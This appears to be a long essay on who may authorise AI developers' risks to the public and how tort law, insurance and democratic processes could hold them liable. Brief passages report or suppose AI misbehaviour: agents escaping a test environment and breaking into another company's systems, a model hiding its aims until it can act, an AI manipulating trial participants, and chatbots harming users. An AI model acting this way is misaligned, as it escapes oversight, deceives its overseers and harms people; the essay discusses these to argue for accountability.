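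Finally, the developer may owe compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* discusses when people can justify to one another routine activities that are risky but useful. One plausible condition is that those who impose the risk are ready to compensate anyone they harm. If criminals use the model to shut down a hospital, it isn't enough for the developer to tell the patients that the release was justified at the time. It could pay for the repairs and the patients' care. After a catastrophe that killed everyone, there would be nobody to compensate, so the developer can meet that part of its duty only by making the catastrophe less likely beforehand.

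## How the duties of private firms differ from those of states

Suppose a city council votes to spray insecticide over a neighbourhood because the mosquitoes there carry a deadly fever. The spray will make a few people ill. Now suppose the council never voted, and a pest-control company sprayed the same chemical. The same mosquitoes die and the same number of people fall ill, but most people would object much more to what the company did. Some may suspect its motives. But even if its owners were conscientious and only wanted to stop the fever, it wasn't their place to decide this for the neighbourhood.

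If that is right, a state may sometimes impose a risk that it would be wrong for a firm to impose. The council's vote gave public authorisation, which is approval of a risky activity by institutions entitled to decide for the people exposed to it. Developers can't get consent from everyone they endanger, so Häggström concluded that they need democratic approval instead.

### The argument from authority

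The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody may impose a large risk on a whole public without public authorisation.
2. Only institutions accountable to that public can give this authorisation.
3. A firm is not such an institution, so it cannot authorise itself.
4. So a firm that imposes a large risk on a whole public acts wrongly unless an accountable institution has authorised it.

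The first premise needs an exception for emergencies. Suppose the developer learns that criminals will attack the hospitals tonight, and it can stop them only by releasing an untested fix that may crash some of the hospitals' machines. No legislature could meet in time, and it would be hard to blame the developer for releasing it. But this exception doesn't cover an ordinary product launch, because the developer chooses the launch date.

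A developer might accept that it needs authorisation and say that it already has it. In a free country people may do what the law does not forbid, and legislators who dislike the result can change the law. This reply has some force when legislators know about a danger and have had time to act. In 2024, for example, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required a way to shut AI models down completely. A Californian developer could say that the state's elected institutions had considered the danger and decided against that rule. But the veto did not approve any particular model, and nobody in the state government could have approved a model's ability to break into computer systems before anyone had discovered that ability.

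The reply is even weaker if the company withheld what it knew, since legislators who do nothing because a company misled them have not agreed to anything. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor (2024), discussing the California bill, recalls that oil companies argued against interference in markets by claiming that too little was known about future damage, even though their own research had shown them the risk of climate change.

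The second premise does not require public officials to make every decision themselves, because authority can be given indirectly. *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, by the political scientists Erman and Furendal, distinguishes direct from indirect authorisation. Citizens of the European Union directly authorise the European Parliament by electing it, and indirectly authorise the European Commission, because governments they elected appoint its members. A private organisation can also receive authority indirectly. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor whether the laws of war are followed.

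*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes this kind of delegation for AI. A government body would license private regulators, and developers certified by one of them would gain protection from lawsuits over harm. If a developer certified by a lax regulator caused a major harm, the government could revoke the regulator's licence, and all the other developers it had certified would lose their protection too. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid regulators known to be lax.

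A certificate from such a regulator would be closer to public authorisation than anything a company issues to itself, since elected officials could withdraw the regulator's licence. But the government body would have no broad power to make rules, so the private regulators would largely decide how much risk is acceptable. Developers would also choose among competing regulators, whereas armies cannot choose a competitor to the Red Cross as their monitor.

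Even if developers understand the risks better than any legislature, knowing how likely a disaster is does not entitle them to decide that other people should accept the risk. Erman and Furendal accept that AI companies have what they call epistemic authority, meaning that others trust their judgement about the facts. But developers may not be good judges of the facts about their own models. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders argues that people with a lot of money or power at stake should not make decisions about such risks alone. He adds that people who have worked hard to build something and make it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers.

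The third premise explains why a company can make a sensible decision without being entitled to make it. Persuasion's *The Case for AI Regulation* (2026) describes how Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for public release and shared it with partners it had picked, including Apple, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could fix weaknesses in software. That was probably wiser than releasing it. The article's complaint is that Anthropic decided alone. (The article also claims that no independent body evaluated Mythos, but METR, an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated an early version in March 2026. METR had no power to forbid a release, however, so its tests were not authorisation either.)

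Companies sometimes offer the public openness instead of seeking its authorisation. Anthropic, for example, publishes a "constitution", a document setting out the values it trains its Claude models to follow. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri replies that transparency "is not the same as democratic authorization". *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes a similar point about the court-like bodies some companies set up, which may make a company's decisions fairer but do not justify its power to make them.

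According to *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), chief executives' essays present artificial general intelligence as a private achievement so important that it entitles the companies to govern it. The paper replies that public money paid for much of the earlier work, including the internet and the basic research behind deep learning. But even a company that had paid for everything itself would be no more entitled to endanger the public, just as owning its aircraft does not entitle a pest-control company to do so.

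The argument is sound for large risks outside emergencies. But authorisation alone does not make a risk permissible, because a majority can vote for something unjust. A vote would not excuse the council for spraying only the poorest street so that the rest of the city could enjoy its gardens.

### People with no vote

Suppose the United States Congress debated the break-in model and approved its release. A patient in a Kenyan hospital cannot vote for Congress or remove it, so by the second premise Congress cannot authorise the risk to her. The American government has no more authority than the company to impose that risk on her. The argument from authority therefore separates firms from states most clearly when the people at risk all live in the state that gives the approval.

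One answer is to ask every government whose people are at risk. But if each had a veto, a single government could block a release that the rest of the world wanted, just as one person could if everyone had to consent. Another answer is an international body appointed by governments. Erman and Furendal point out that global institutions usually have a democratic deficit, because citizens find it hard to follow and influence decisions made so far from their daily lives. Such a body could still have indirect authority, at least over people who can vote their own governments out.

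Many people live under governments that hold no free elections. Such a government is not accountable to its citizens in the way the second premise requires, so it cannot authorise a large risk even to them. The argument is therefore about whether an institution is accountable, and some states, like firms, are not.

When an elected home government approves the risk, it therefore answers its own citizens' complaint that nobody authorised it, but not the Kenyan patient's. She also needs protection that does not depend on having a vote, which human rights are meant to provide.

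### Protect, respect and remedy

The United Nations first tried to give companies almost the same human-rights duties as states. An expert body drafted Norms that would have made companies directly responsible under international law for promoting, respecting and protecting human rights. Business groups and human-rights campaigners fought bitterly over the draft and few governments supported it, so the UN's Commission on Human Rights declined to act. In 2005 it asked for a special representative to start again. The Secretary-General appointed John Ruggie, a political scientist, who held 47 consultations around the world.

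Ruggie (2011), in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, assigned different duties to states and firms. States must protect people within their territory or jurisdiction from abuse by others, including companies. Companies should respect human rights by not infringing them and by dealing with any harm they are involved in. Victims should be able to get a remedy, through the courts or in other ways, and companies should help repair harm they cause or contribute to. The Human Rights Council endorsed the Principles in June 2011, according to the UN Development Programme's page on the *Guiding Principles* (2011).

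A company's responsibility is narrower than a state's in one respect. A state that lets criminals shut down hospitals may be failing in its duty even if no official helped them, while a developer has no general duty to protect hospitals from criminals it has nothing to do with. But a company's responsibility is also wider, because Ruggie applies it wherever the company operates, whatever the local law requires and whether or not the local government meets its own duties. He also says that good works do not offset a failure to respect rights, so a developer cannot excuse endangering patients by pointing to new medicines its model has found.

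The Principles cover possible harm as well as harm that has already happened. In the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a working group of experts examined how governments and businesses buy and use AI. The report does not directly cover the companies that build models, but the group noted that the responsibility to respect rights applies at every stage of an AI system's life. A developer therefore has to consider this responsibility before release.

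Ruggie asks companies to follow a continuing process that he calls human rights due diligence. (International lawyers also use "due diligence" for something else, a duty that states owe one another.) It has four parts:

- **Assess.** The developer should find out whose rights its model could harm, as early as possible and again before major decisions such as a launch. It should consult the people affected, or independent experts if it can't reach them. Looking only at risks to the company, such as lawsuits, is not enough.
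- **Prevent.** Someone with enough authority and money should be in charge of acting on the findings. In the hospital case, this person must be able to delay the release.
- **Track.** The developer should check whether its precautions work, using measurements and reports from outsiders. Hospitals might notice attacks that the company's own monitoring had missed.
- **Account.** The developer should be ready to explain what it has done, and report formally if the possible harm is severe. Outsiders need enough information to judge its response, but the report must not put the people affected at further risk. So the developer should not publish instructions for breaking into hospitals.

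How much a company must do depends partly on its size, but a small company that could do severe harm must take correspondingly serious measures. Ruggie judges severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. A start-up with a dangerous model would therefore have to take such measures even if it had only thirty employees.

A company's responsibility also depends on how it is involved. If the developer's own test system attacks a hospital, the developer causes the harm. If a customer uses the model in an attack, the developer may have contributed to the harm, and should stop contributing and use its leverage to reduce the harm that remains. Leverage means the ability to change what the wrongdoer does. A developer that sells access can close the customer's account, but one that has published the model's weights has little leverage over whoever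 downloaded them.

None of this binds a developer the way a treaty binds a state. Ruggie writes that states "must" protect human rights but companies "should" respect them, and that nothing in the Principles creates new obligations under international law. The Human Rights Council can endorse a standard for companies, but that does not make it law. A patient who showed that a developer had ignored the Principles could not win damages unless a national law gave her a claim.

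The Kenyan patient's own government must protect her, but it may have no power over an American company. The American government does have that power, but Ruggie wrote in 2011 that human-rights law did not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad. He added that they were not generally forbidden to do so either, and that they had strong policy reasons to make clear that they expect companies to respect rights abroad.

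### What a company is for

One explanation for the different duties of firms and states is that they have different jobs. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that a company's executives should make as much money as possible within the rules of society, by which he meant both law and ethical custom. He said that executives work for the owners, so if they spend the owners' money on social aims, they are in effect imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it, which is a job for elected officials.

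Friedman therefore held something close to the argument from authority. But if an executive must be elected before she can spend shareholders' money for the public's good, it is hard to see why she can endanger the public to benefit shareholders without being elected. Friedman would answer that government should make rules against harming outsiders. That works well for a chemical factory under settled pollution laws, but less well for a developer whose new model can do things legislators haven't yet heard of. Ethical custom might fill some of the gap, since few people think it decent to endanger strangers for money, but nobody has had time to form customs about frontier models.

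According to stakeholder theory, executives should consider everyone with a stake in the company. The philosopher R. Edward Freeman, whose 1984 book made the theory popular, defined a stakeholder as any group or individual who can affect the company's success or is affected by it. This includes the hospital patients, so on this theory the company should consider them even if no law requires it.

The theory doesn't help much, though, in weighing the patients' interests against those of customers, staff and investors. It can also give executives more of the power that worried Friedman. A board that weighs the danger to hospitals against faster medical research is making the kind of decision the council made about the insecticide, and generous motives don't make the board more accountable to the public.

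In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Heath takes a position between Friedman and Freeman. He argues that companies' pursuit of profit is justified because, under the right conditions, competition pushes them to make things people want at a low cost. Those conditions fail if a company can hide defects from its customers, or if some of the costs of its product fall on people outside the sale. Profit earned in these ways lacks this justification, so Heath thinks a company should not pursue it even where the law allows it.

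Suppose that releasing the model now, instead of in a month, would earn the developer an extra $50 million, be worth a further $30 million to its customers, and add $200 million to the losses that hospitals can expect from attacks. The net loss would be $120 million, but the developer would still make money because the hospitals, which are not part of the sale, would bear the losses from attacks. On Heath's view, the developer should wait, but it would not have to give the $50 million to charity or run the hospitals' security for them.

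Catastrophic risk is an extreme case of an unpriced cost. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $100 trillion of damage can lose at most 1% of it, so even a company that expects to pay for all the harm it can afford has too little reason to be careful. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, add that a developer which slows down for the sake of safety bears the competitive cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to society at large. (Whether that excuses the developer is a separate matter.)

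Heath's account fits frontier developers best because it explains what is wrong with a legal but reckless release without requiring executives to decide what is good for humanity. Its gap is consent. If the developer fully compensated the hospitals in advance and still made a profit, the cost would be priced, but some patients might die in an attack without ever having been asked to accept the risk. Heath gives a company a reason not to profit at the patients' expense, but the company would still need public authorisation to impose a large risk.

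### When the state is the developer

Some people fear a government with a powerful model more than a company with one, although states have so far looked like the safer decision-makers. States have armies and police, and can tax and imprison people. A government that does something terrible may also appoint the prosecutor who would decide whether to bring charges, whereas a company may face prosecution.

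Governments can also keep secrets better than private firms can. The United States was a democracy in 1945, yet it kept the Trinity test secret from almost everyone the test might have endangered. Voters can't hold officials to account for a programme they have never heard of. A few legislators might oversee it in secret, which is better than no oversight, but they would be authorising it on behalf of people who could not find out what had been approved.

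Someone injured by a government's model may also have trouble suing. Under the rule of state immunity, courts in one country will generally not hear claims about another state's use of governmental power, such as a military operation. The Kenyan patient would probably find it easier to sue a company.

The law on AI makes some of its widest exceptions in the areas where states are most dangerous. The United Nations working group describes the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights as the first legally binding international instrument in the field. The convention applies to public authorities and to private bodies acting for them, but exempts national security and defence, among other things. A government could therefore build a model to attack foreign computers without being bound by the convention.

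These are good reasons not to let a government build frontier models in secret, but they don't show that companies may do without public authorisation. The argument from authority is about who must approve a large risk, not who should build the model. It counts against a defence ministry that approves its own work much as it counts against a firm. Saunders's warning about people judging what they have built applies to officials too, so a state developer should need approval from a legislature or a regulator independent of it.

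Open Forum's *Gods and demons* reports that, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Sam Altman called for a debate about whether to give more power over advanced AI to a "democratically elected government or unelected private companies". A country can divide this power by letting companies build the models, an elected government decide which risks are acceptable, and courts stop both from breaking the law. This division becomes harder to maintain as companies and governments work together more closely. Ruggie recommends extra safeguards where a state owns a company, controls it or gives it substantial support, because harm done by the company may then breach the state's own obligations.

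### Giving the public a say

Elections are an imprecise way to authorise particular risks, since people vote on many issues at once and developers release new models every few months. Allison Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, complains that a few private firms are writing the rules of a new AI-driven system without input from citizens. Several writers have proposed ways to give the public more influence.

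Some companies have already run experiments. In 2023 Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for Claude and vote on them. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, report that Anthropic used the results to train a research model, and used one clause in training a model that it released. They propose a scale, from 0 to 5, for how much power a democratic process has. Here it is applied to the release of the break-in model:

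| Level | What the democratic process does | Release of the break-in model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision | A citizens' panel gives advice, and the company decides what to do with it |
| 2 | Specifies the decision | The panel's decision takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must do what the panel decides, if that is feasible and legal |
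| 4 | Starts automatically | A dangerous test result triggers a panel, whose decision is binding |
| 5 | Governs the process itself | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when panels meet and how they work |

Anthropic's experiment is at about level 1, because the company chose the question and decided what to do with the answers. Ovadya and colleagues do not recommend rushing to level 5. A binding decision by a badly informed or unrepresentative panel could be worse than good advice.

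Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, doubt that company-run panels will do much to spread power. A general-purpose model affects so many people that a panel will probably leave some of them out, and the company can keep awkward questions off the agenda. The company might ask the public how polite a chatbot should be but not whether to delay a profitable release.

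Cohen and Suzor propose public contestability, which means that outsiders can challenge a decision and get a response. They name three conditions. People must be able to organise, since a single patient has neither the time nor the expertise to take on a developer. Power must be divided, so that the company is not the only judge of complaints against it. And people need information from sources other than the company. Contestability can catch mistakes that a panel missed. But most challenges come after the decision, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe, so contestability would have to include a way to challenge a release before it happened.

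In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier proposes a standing citizens' council. One hundred randomly chosen Americans would serve for two years, after three months of training. They would select three model constitutions from those submitted by companies, research organisations, and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A developer would have to train its model on one of the three to win any federal contract that required it. No law would force developers to take part, but Frazier expects few to give up so much business.

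The council would have real influence without needing an act of Congress for each model. But it would choose the values models should follow, not decide whether a given model is safe enough to release. The break-in model could follow an excellent constitution until a criminal found a way around it. A developer could also turn down federal contracts and carry on as before. The council would not represent anyone outside the United States.

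OpenAI accepts the main point of the argument from authority, at least in words. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that society should decide how to manage frontier risks through "representative government, not by private companies acting alone". It asks Congress to require that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, test the most capable models before release. It also asks for yearly independent audits and whistleblower protections.

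Yet OpenAI does not want CAISI to approve or block releases. CAISI would test a model and recommend precautions. The developer would then decide whether to release it, and would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. So even if CAISI found the break-in ability and advised a delay, the developer could release the model the next day with an explanation.

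OpenAI could reply that if Congress passed this law, elected representatives would have delegated the decision to developers. OpenAI also argues that CAISI needs time to build expertise. That is a fair reason to give the agency new powers gradually, because a weak agency with a veto might block useful models and approve dangerous ones. But governments gave the Red Cross its mandate as a body that was supposed to be neutral between the armies, whereas OpenAI's plan would give the decision to developers, who profit from release. Even if Congress authorised this procedure, no public body would have authorised the risk of a particular release.

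### What 272 experts think

The study by Saeri and colleagues gives the best evidence of what specialists think about who is responsible. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then change their own. Of the 272 people they recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and false information, but rated responsibility only for those they knew about.

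For each risk, the experts rated seven groups from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible". Developers of general-purpose models received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the researchers counted as one group, also received 4 or 5 for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that governance actors have "extreme responsibility for managing these problems, even more than private companies".

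The results show that few in a large group of specialists would accept a developer's claim that safety is the government's job, or a government's claim that it can leave safety to developers. The results do not show how to divide the work, because the scores do not have to add up to a fixed total, and developers and governments can both score 5. The researchers warn that when many parties share responsibility, nobody may end up responsible.

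The scores are also hard to read as moral judgements. The researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for a single rating. Suppose a health ministry has a strong obligation to protect hospitals but no technical skill, while a cloud company could easily cut off a dangerous model but has only a weak obligation to do so. An expert might give both a 3. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the ability to act from the obligation to act.

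The panel may not represent experts in general, either. Some members volunteered, and the researchers think such people may be more worried than their colleagues. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, so it included few people from most of the countries that have no say over frontier models.

Even a perfectly representative panel would not settle the moral question. Experts on AI risk know a lot about who can prevent a disaster, and their agreement on that is good evidence. But Saeri and colleagues describe the remaining disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, meaning it concerns what people ought to do and more data would not resolve it. Experts who agree on such a question still need good reasons, and seeing one another's answers may have drawn some of them together. The public also did not choose them to decide on its behalf, so if all 272 had said that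 the developer may release the break-in model, the patients would have had well-informed advice but no public authorisation.

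## Reasonable care and liability for harm

A developer in the United States can usually release a model without any public body's permission, but it still has duties under tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A developer owes this duty to anyone its work foreseeably puts at risk, including the hospital patients.

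A patient who sues an AI developer for negligence must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty by failing to take a reasonable precaution, and that the breach caused her a kind of injury the law compensates. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under current American law.

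### Duty

Under *Palsgraf*, the duty covers only foreseeable harm, and the developer in the hospital case had its own test result pointing to the risk. Other developers may also struggle to call an attack unforeseeable, since many publicly warn that criminals could misuse their models. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges apply foreseeability loosely, and sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay.

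The duty is also much narrower when nobody suffers physical harm. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that cheats a customer out of her savings. A human salesman who did this would be liable for fraud. But the agent is not a legal person, and negligence law seldom requires anyone to protect others from purely financial loss, so the customer may have nobody to sue. Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem" and finds the same gap where a chatbot's sexual messages cause a child severe distress. He proposes that courts require developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

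### Breach and the Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < PL. If the precaution only makes the accident less likely, the owner is negligent when B is less than the resulting reduction in expected loss.

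Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $50 billion loss, and the developer could halve that chance by spending $20 million on better safeguards. The safeguards would reduce the expected loss from $50 million to $25 million. Reasonable care requires them because that reduction is larger than their cost.

The probability is the hard part of the formula to estimate. If the chance of the loss were below 0.08%, the same safeguards would save less than $20 million and the formula would not require them. Nobody can measure the danger from a new model precisely enough to tell 0.08% from 0.1%, so in practice a jury would hear experts disagree about the probability.

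Courts also look at what other companies do, though following industry practice is not a complete defence. In 1932, Hand's court held that tugboats were unfit for sea because they lacked working radio receivers, although tugs commonly sailed without them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the judgment compared the cost of a radio with the value of the cargo lost because the tugs had none. A developer might likewise be negligent for leaving out the $20 million safeguards, even if its rivals left them out too.

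The law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that courts would look very far into a developer's decisions. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares the developer to a driver who runs someone over. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether his trip was worth the danger. A court might similarly ask whether a developer ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have trained or released such a poorly understood model. A developer that used the standard tests and safeguards will probably escape liability even if they are inadequate.

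The injured person usually has to identify a better precaution and show that it would have worked. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT had drawn up a 25-day plan for stopping her medication. They point to OpenAI's published rules for its models, which absolutely forbid reproducing copyrighted text but give less authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice, and argue that OpenAI knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the allegations are unproven and that OpenAI has since discontinued the model. The parents' argument is clever because their example of a better precaution comes from the defendant. But an absolute rule would deny useful answers to some of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT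 about health each week, and a court using Hand's formula would have to count that as part of the burden.

A recent ruling may make such arguments harder in California, where several developers have their headquarters. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, patients claimed that a drug company had taken too long to develop a safer version of an HIV medicine, but conceded that the medicine they took was not defective. Mondaq's *No Defect, No Duty* reports that the California Supreme Court ruled against them six to one in August 2026, holding that the company owed users of a non-defective drug no duty of care in deciding whether and when to market a better one. A developer will probably cite this ruling against anyone who complains only that it could have released a safer model sooner. The hospital patients would do better to argue that this model was defective, or that the developer was careless in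 releasing it.

Ramakrishnan would spare some victims from having to prove a specific failure. He thinks that if a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, the family will probably find evidence of carelessness in the company's files, but the expense of the search may push them into a poor settlement or keep them from suing. Under his "behavioral malfunction doctrine", a jury could infer carelessness from the chatbot's behaviour alone, much as it may when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. The doctrine would probably help that family more than the hospital patients, because a model that helps a skilled criminal may be doing just what its user asked.

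### Causation and damage

The patient must also show that she would not have been injured if the developer had taken reasonable care. She may not know that the attacker used a model. If she does, the developer can argue that the attacker would have found another tool, or that the firm that sold the hospital its faulty software is to blame. In California, however, a law passed in 2025 bars defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously.

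The attacker's choice to commit a crime also makes the patients' claim harder. American courts increasingly treat a third party's misuse as breaking the chain of causation only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. This helps the patients, because the developer foresaw the misuse. However, Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that some courts have protected gun makers even from claims about foreseeable misuse, partly because they feared the social consequences of allowing such claims. States that disagree about gun makers may also disagree about developers.

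Finally, negligence requires damage. Pedestrians cannot sue a drunk driver in negligence for passing them safely, even if he wronged them by exposing them to the risk. In November 2026, nonprofit groups asked a California state court to freeze the development of AI that could escape human control. Atkins (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*, reports that they are suing five companies. Because the catastrophes they are suing over have not happened, they face a harder task than someone who is already injured.

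Courts can act before an injury when the danger is specific. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the judge kept his account closed for the time being and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. Such an order requires a known danger to a particular person, so a patient who has never heard of the break-in model could not ask for one.

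### Product liability and strict liability

Product liability is a separate body of law about defective goods. In most American states, a manufacturer must pay for injuries from a product that left the factory with a fault, however careful the manufacturer was. Claims about a bad design or a missing warning often resemble negligence claims, because the court asks whether a reasonable alternative existed. Some states ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

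Whether an AI model is a product is unsettled, since the law has usually treated software as a service unless it is part of a physical object. Ramakrishnan notes that even if courts decide that models are products, product liability would leave gaps, because it applies to things that companies sell or distribute. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI had not sold to anyone escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Product liability would also do little for people harmed by a stolen model.

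Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities applies even to people who took every reasonable precaution. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries that result. Courts consider how great the danger is, whether care can remove it, how common the activity is and how much good it does when deciding whether an activity qualifies. Weil argues that training and releasing frontier models should qualify, because developers don't understand their models well enough for ordinary care to make them safe.

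Judges have been slow to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that carry strict liability. They also rarely hold a manufacturer liable under this rule for a dangerous object after selling it. The rule therefore fits harm from an AI system that escapes during testing better than harm from a customer's misuse.

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they do, while they can charge for only part of the good. Suppose a release would earn the developer $100 million, bring strangers $300 million of benefits that they don't pay for, and cause $200 million of harm despite every reasonable precaution. Society would gain $200 million overall, but a strictly liable developer would lose $100 million, so it would not release the model. Weil replies that if the benefits are greater than the risks, developers and their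 customers should be willing to pay for the harm. That reply holds when the customers get the benefits, but in this example most of the benefits go to strangers.

A negligence rule would allow the release and leave the injured to bear the $200 million. This is hard to reconcile with Hansson's rule that people should face a risk only as part of a fair exchange. A government could avoid both results by subsidising the benefits and making the developer pay for the harm.

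### When the loss is larger than the company

A company that cannot pay what a court orders is judgment-proof. Suppose the developer in the Hand example has only $30 billion to cover the $50 billion loss. If it is strictly liable, its expected payout is $30 million without the safeguards and $15 million with them. The safeguards cost $20 million, so it has no financial reason to buy them, although they would save society $25 million. They would pay for themselves only if the developer had at least $40 billion to lose.

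A negligence rule can work better here, because a developer that takes the required precaution owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway. Buying the safeguards would save it the whole $30 million if a court were certain to find it negligent without them. If the developer thinks victims have only an even chance of proving their case, the saving falls to $15 million again.

| Rule and developer's means | Expected payout without safeguards | Expected payout with safeguards | Saving | Worth $20 million to the developer? |
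|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, can pay in full | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, can pay $30 billion | $30 million | $15 million | $15 million | No |
| Negligence, can pay $30 billion, breach certain to come out | $30 million | $0 | $30 million | Yes |
| Negligence, can pay $30 billion, even chance of proving breach | $15 million | $0 | $15 million | No |

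Neither rule does much about the very largest disasters, since a company can lose no more than it owns.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make developers pay for the largest risks earlier, when something smaller goes wrong. Ordinary damages compensate the victim, and courts can add punitive damages, usually for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil proposes that courts also award punitive damages when a model causes a limited harm that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe.

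Weil imagines a drug company that asks an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted this. A more patient system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something much worse. Weil would therefore make the responsible company pay for both the participants' injuries and the risk of the larger disaster.

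The scheme depends on how common near misses are. In the Hand example, the developer could not pay the last $20 billion of the loss. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could make up the difference by adding $20 million to the damages in each. If there were only ten, they would have to add $2 billion each time. Weil says 1,000 near misses would allow punitive damages to cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If that loss is $30 billion, the limit is $30 trillion. At $10 million per life, this would cover three million deaths but not eight billion.

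The least trustworthy models might also give the fewest warnings, because a model that hides its aims until it can act on them would cause few near misses beforehand. Its developer would therefore pay little in damages. Weil accepts that if such warnings prove rare, governments may need to approve models in advance, as they do medicines.

Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and Weil says researchers still need to develop ways of doing this. American constitutional law also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few punitive awards much more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the participants in the drug trial received $5 million for their injuries, they could seldom expect much more than $45 million in punitive damages, however large the catastrophe they had narrowly escaped.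 The proposal is a good way to make developers take small accidents seriously, but it cannot replace controls before release.

### The nuclear model and insurance

Nuclear power companies also run a small risk of losses they could not pay for. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor owners buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, they all contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide roughly $16 billion, which is also the limit of the owners' liability. International treaties on nuclear accidents make the plant's operator liable regardless of fault, so victims don't have to work out which supplier made the mistake. The treaties also require the operator to insure and usually allow a cap on its liability.

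Kierans and colleagues suggest capping the liability of AI developers that meet certified safety standards. They also note that nuclear operators are liable for harm done by outsiders if the operators' security was inadequate. By that standard, a developer with poor safeguards would have to pay the hospital patients even though a criminal carried out the attack.

Weil rejects the cap because it is designed to compensate victims, whereas he wants liability to make developers more careful. The Hand example supports his view, since with liability capped at $16 billion, the safeguards would save a strictly liable developer only $8 million. He also argues that governments know how to make reactors safe by regulation, but that nobody can yet write rules that would make a frontier model safe.

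Compulsory insurance without a cap is more promising, because the insurer can charge a careless developer more before anyone gets hurt. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) reports that insurers are already trying out policies for losses caused by chatbots' false statements. Those losses are small and fairly easy to count. For catastrophes, insurers would have little past experience to base prices on, so a state might have to act as the insurer of last resort. Tran asks why taxpayers should support private AI companies when the public benefit is less clear than it is with vaccines or clean energy. If a state agreed to pay for the largest losses, it would have a strong reason to inspect the models first.

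### Reasons not to look

Ramakrishnan supports negligence liability but thinks it may discourage developers from looking for dangers and from telling anyone what they find. In the hospital case, the test result is the patients' best evidence that the developer foresaw the danger. If the developer had never run the test, it could more easily have said that it did not know. This disincentive is worrying because the public depends on developers to discover what their own models can do.

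The most direct reply is that failing to test for dangers can itself be negligent. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without carefully checking how people might misuse it, after which a criminal uses it to build a computer worm. They think the company would plausibly be liable. But a victim would still have to show what a proper test would have found, which is hard if nobody ran one. The reply is also weaker for dangers that no one has thought to test for than for those with well-known tests.

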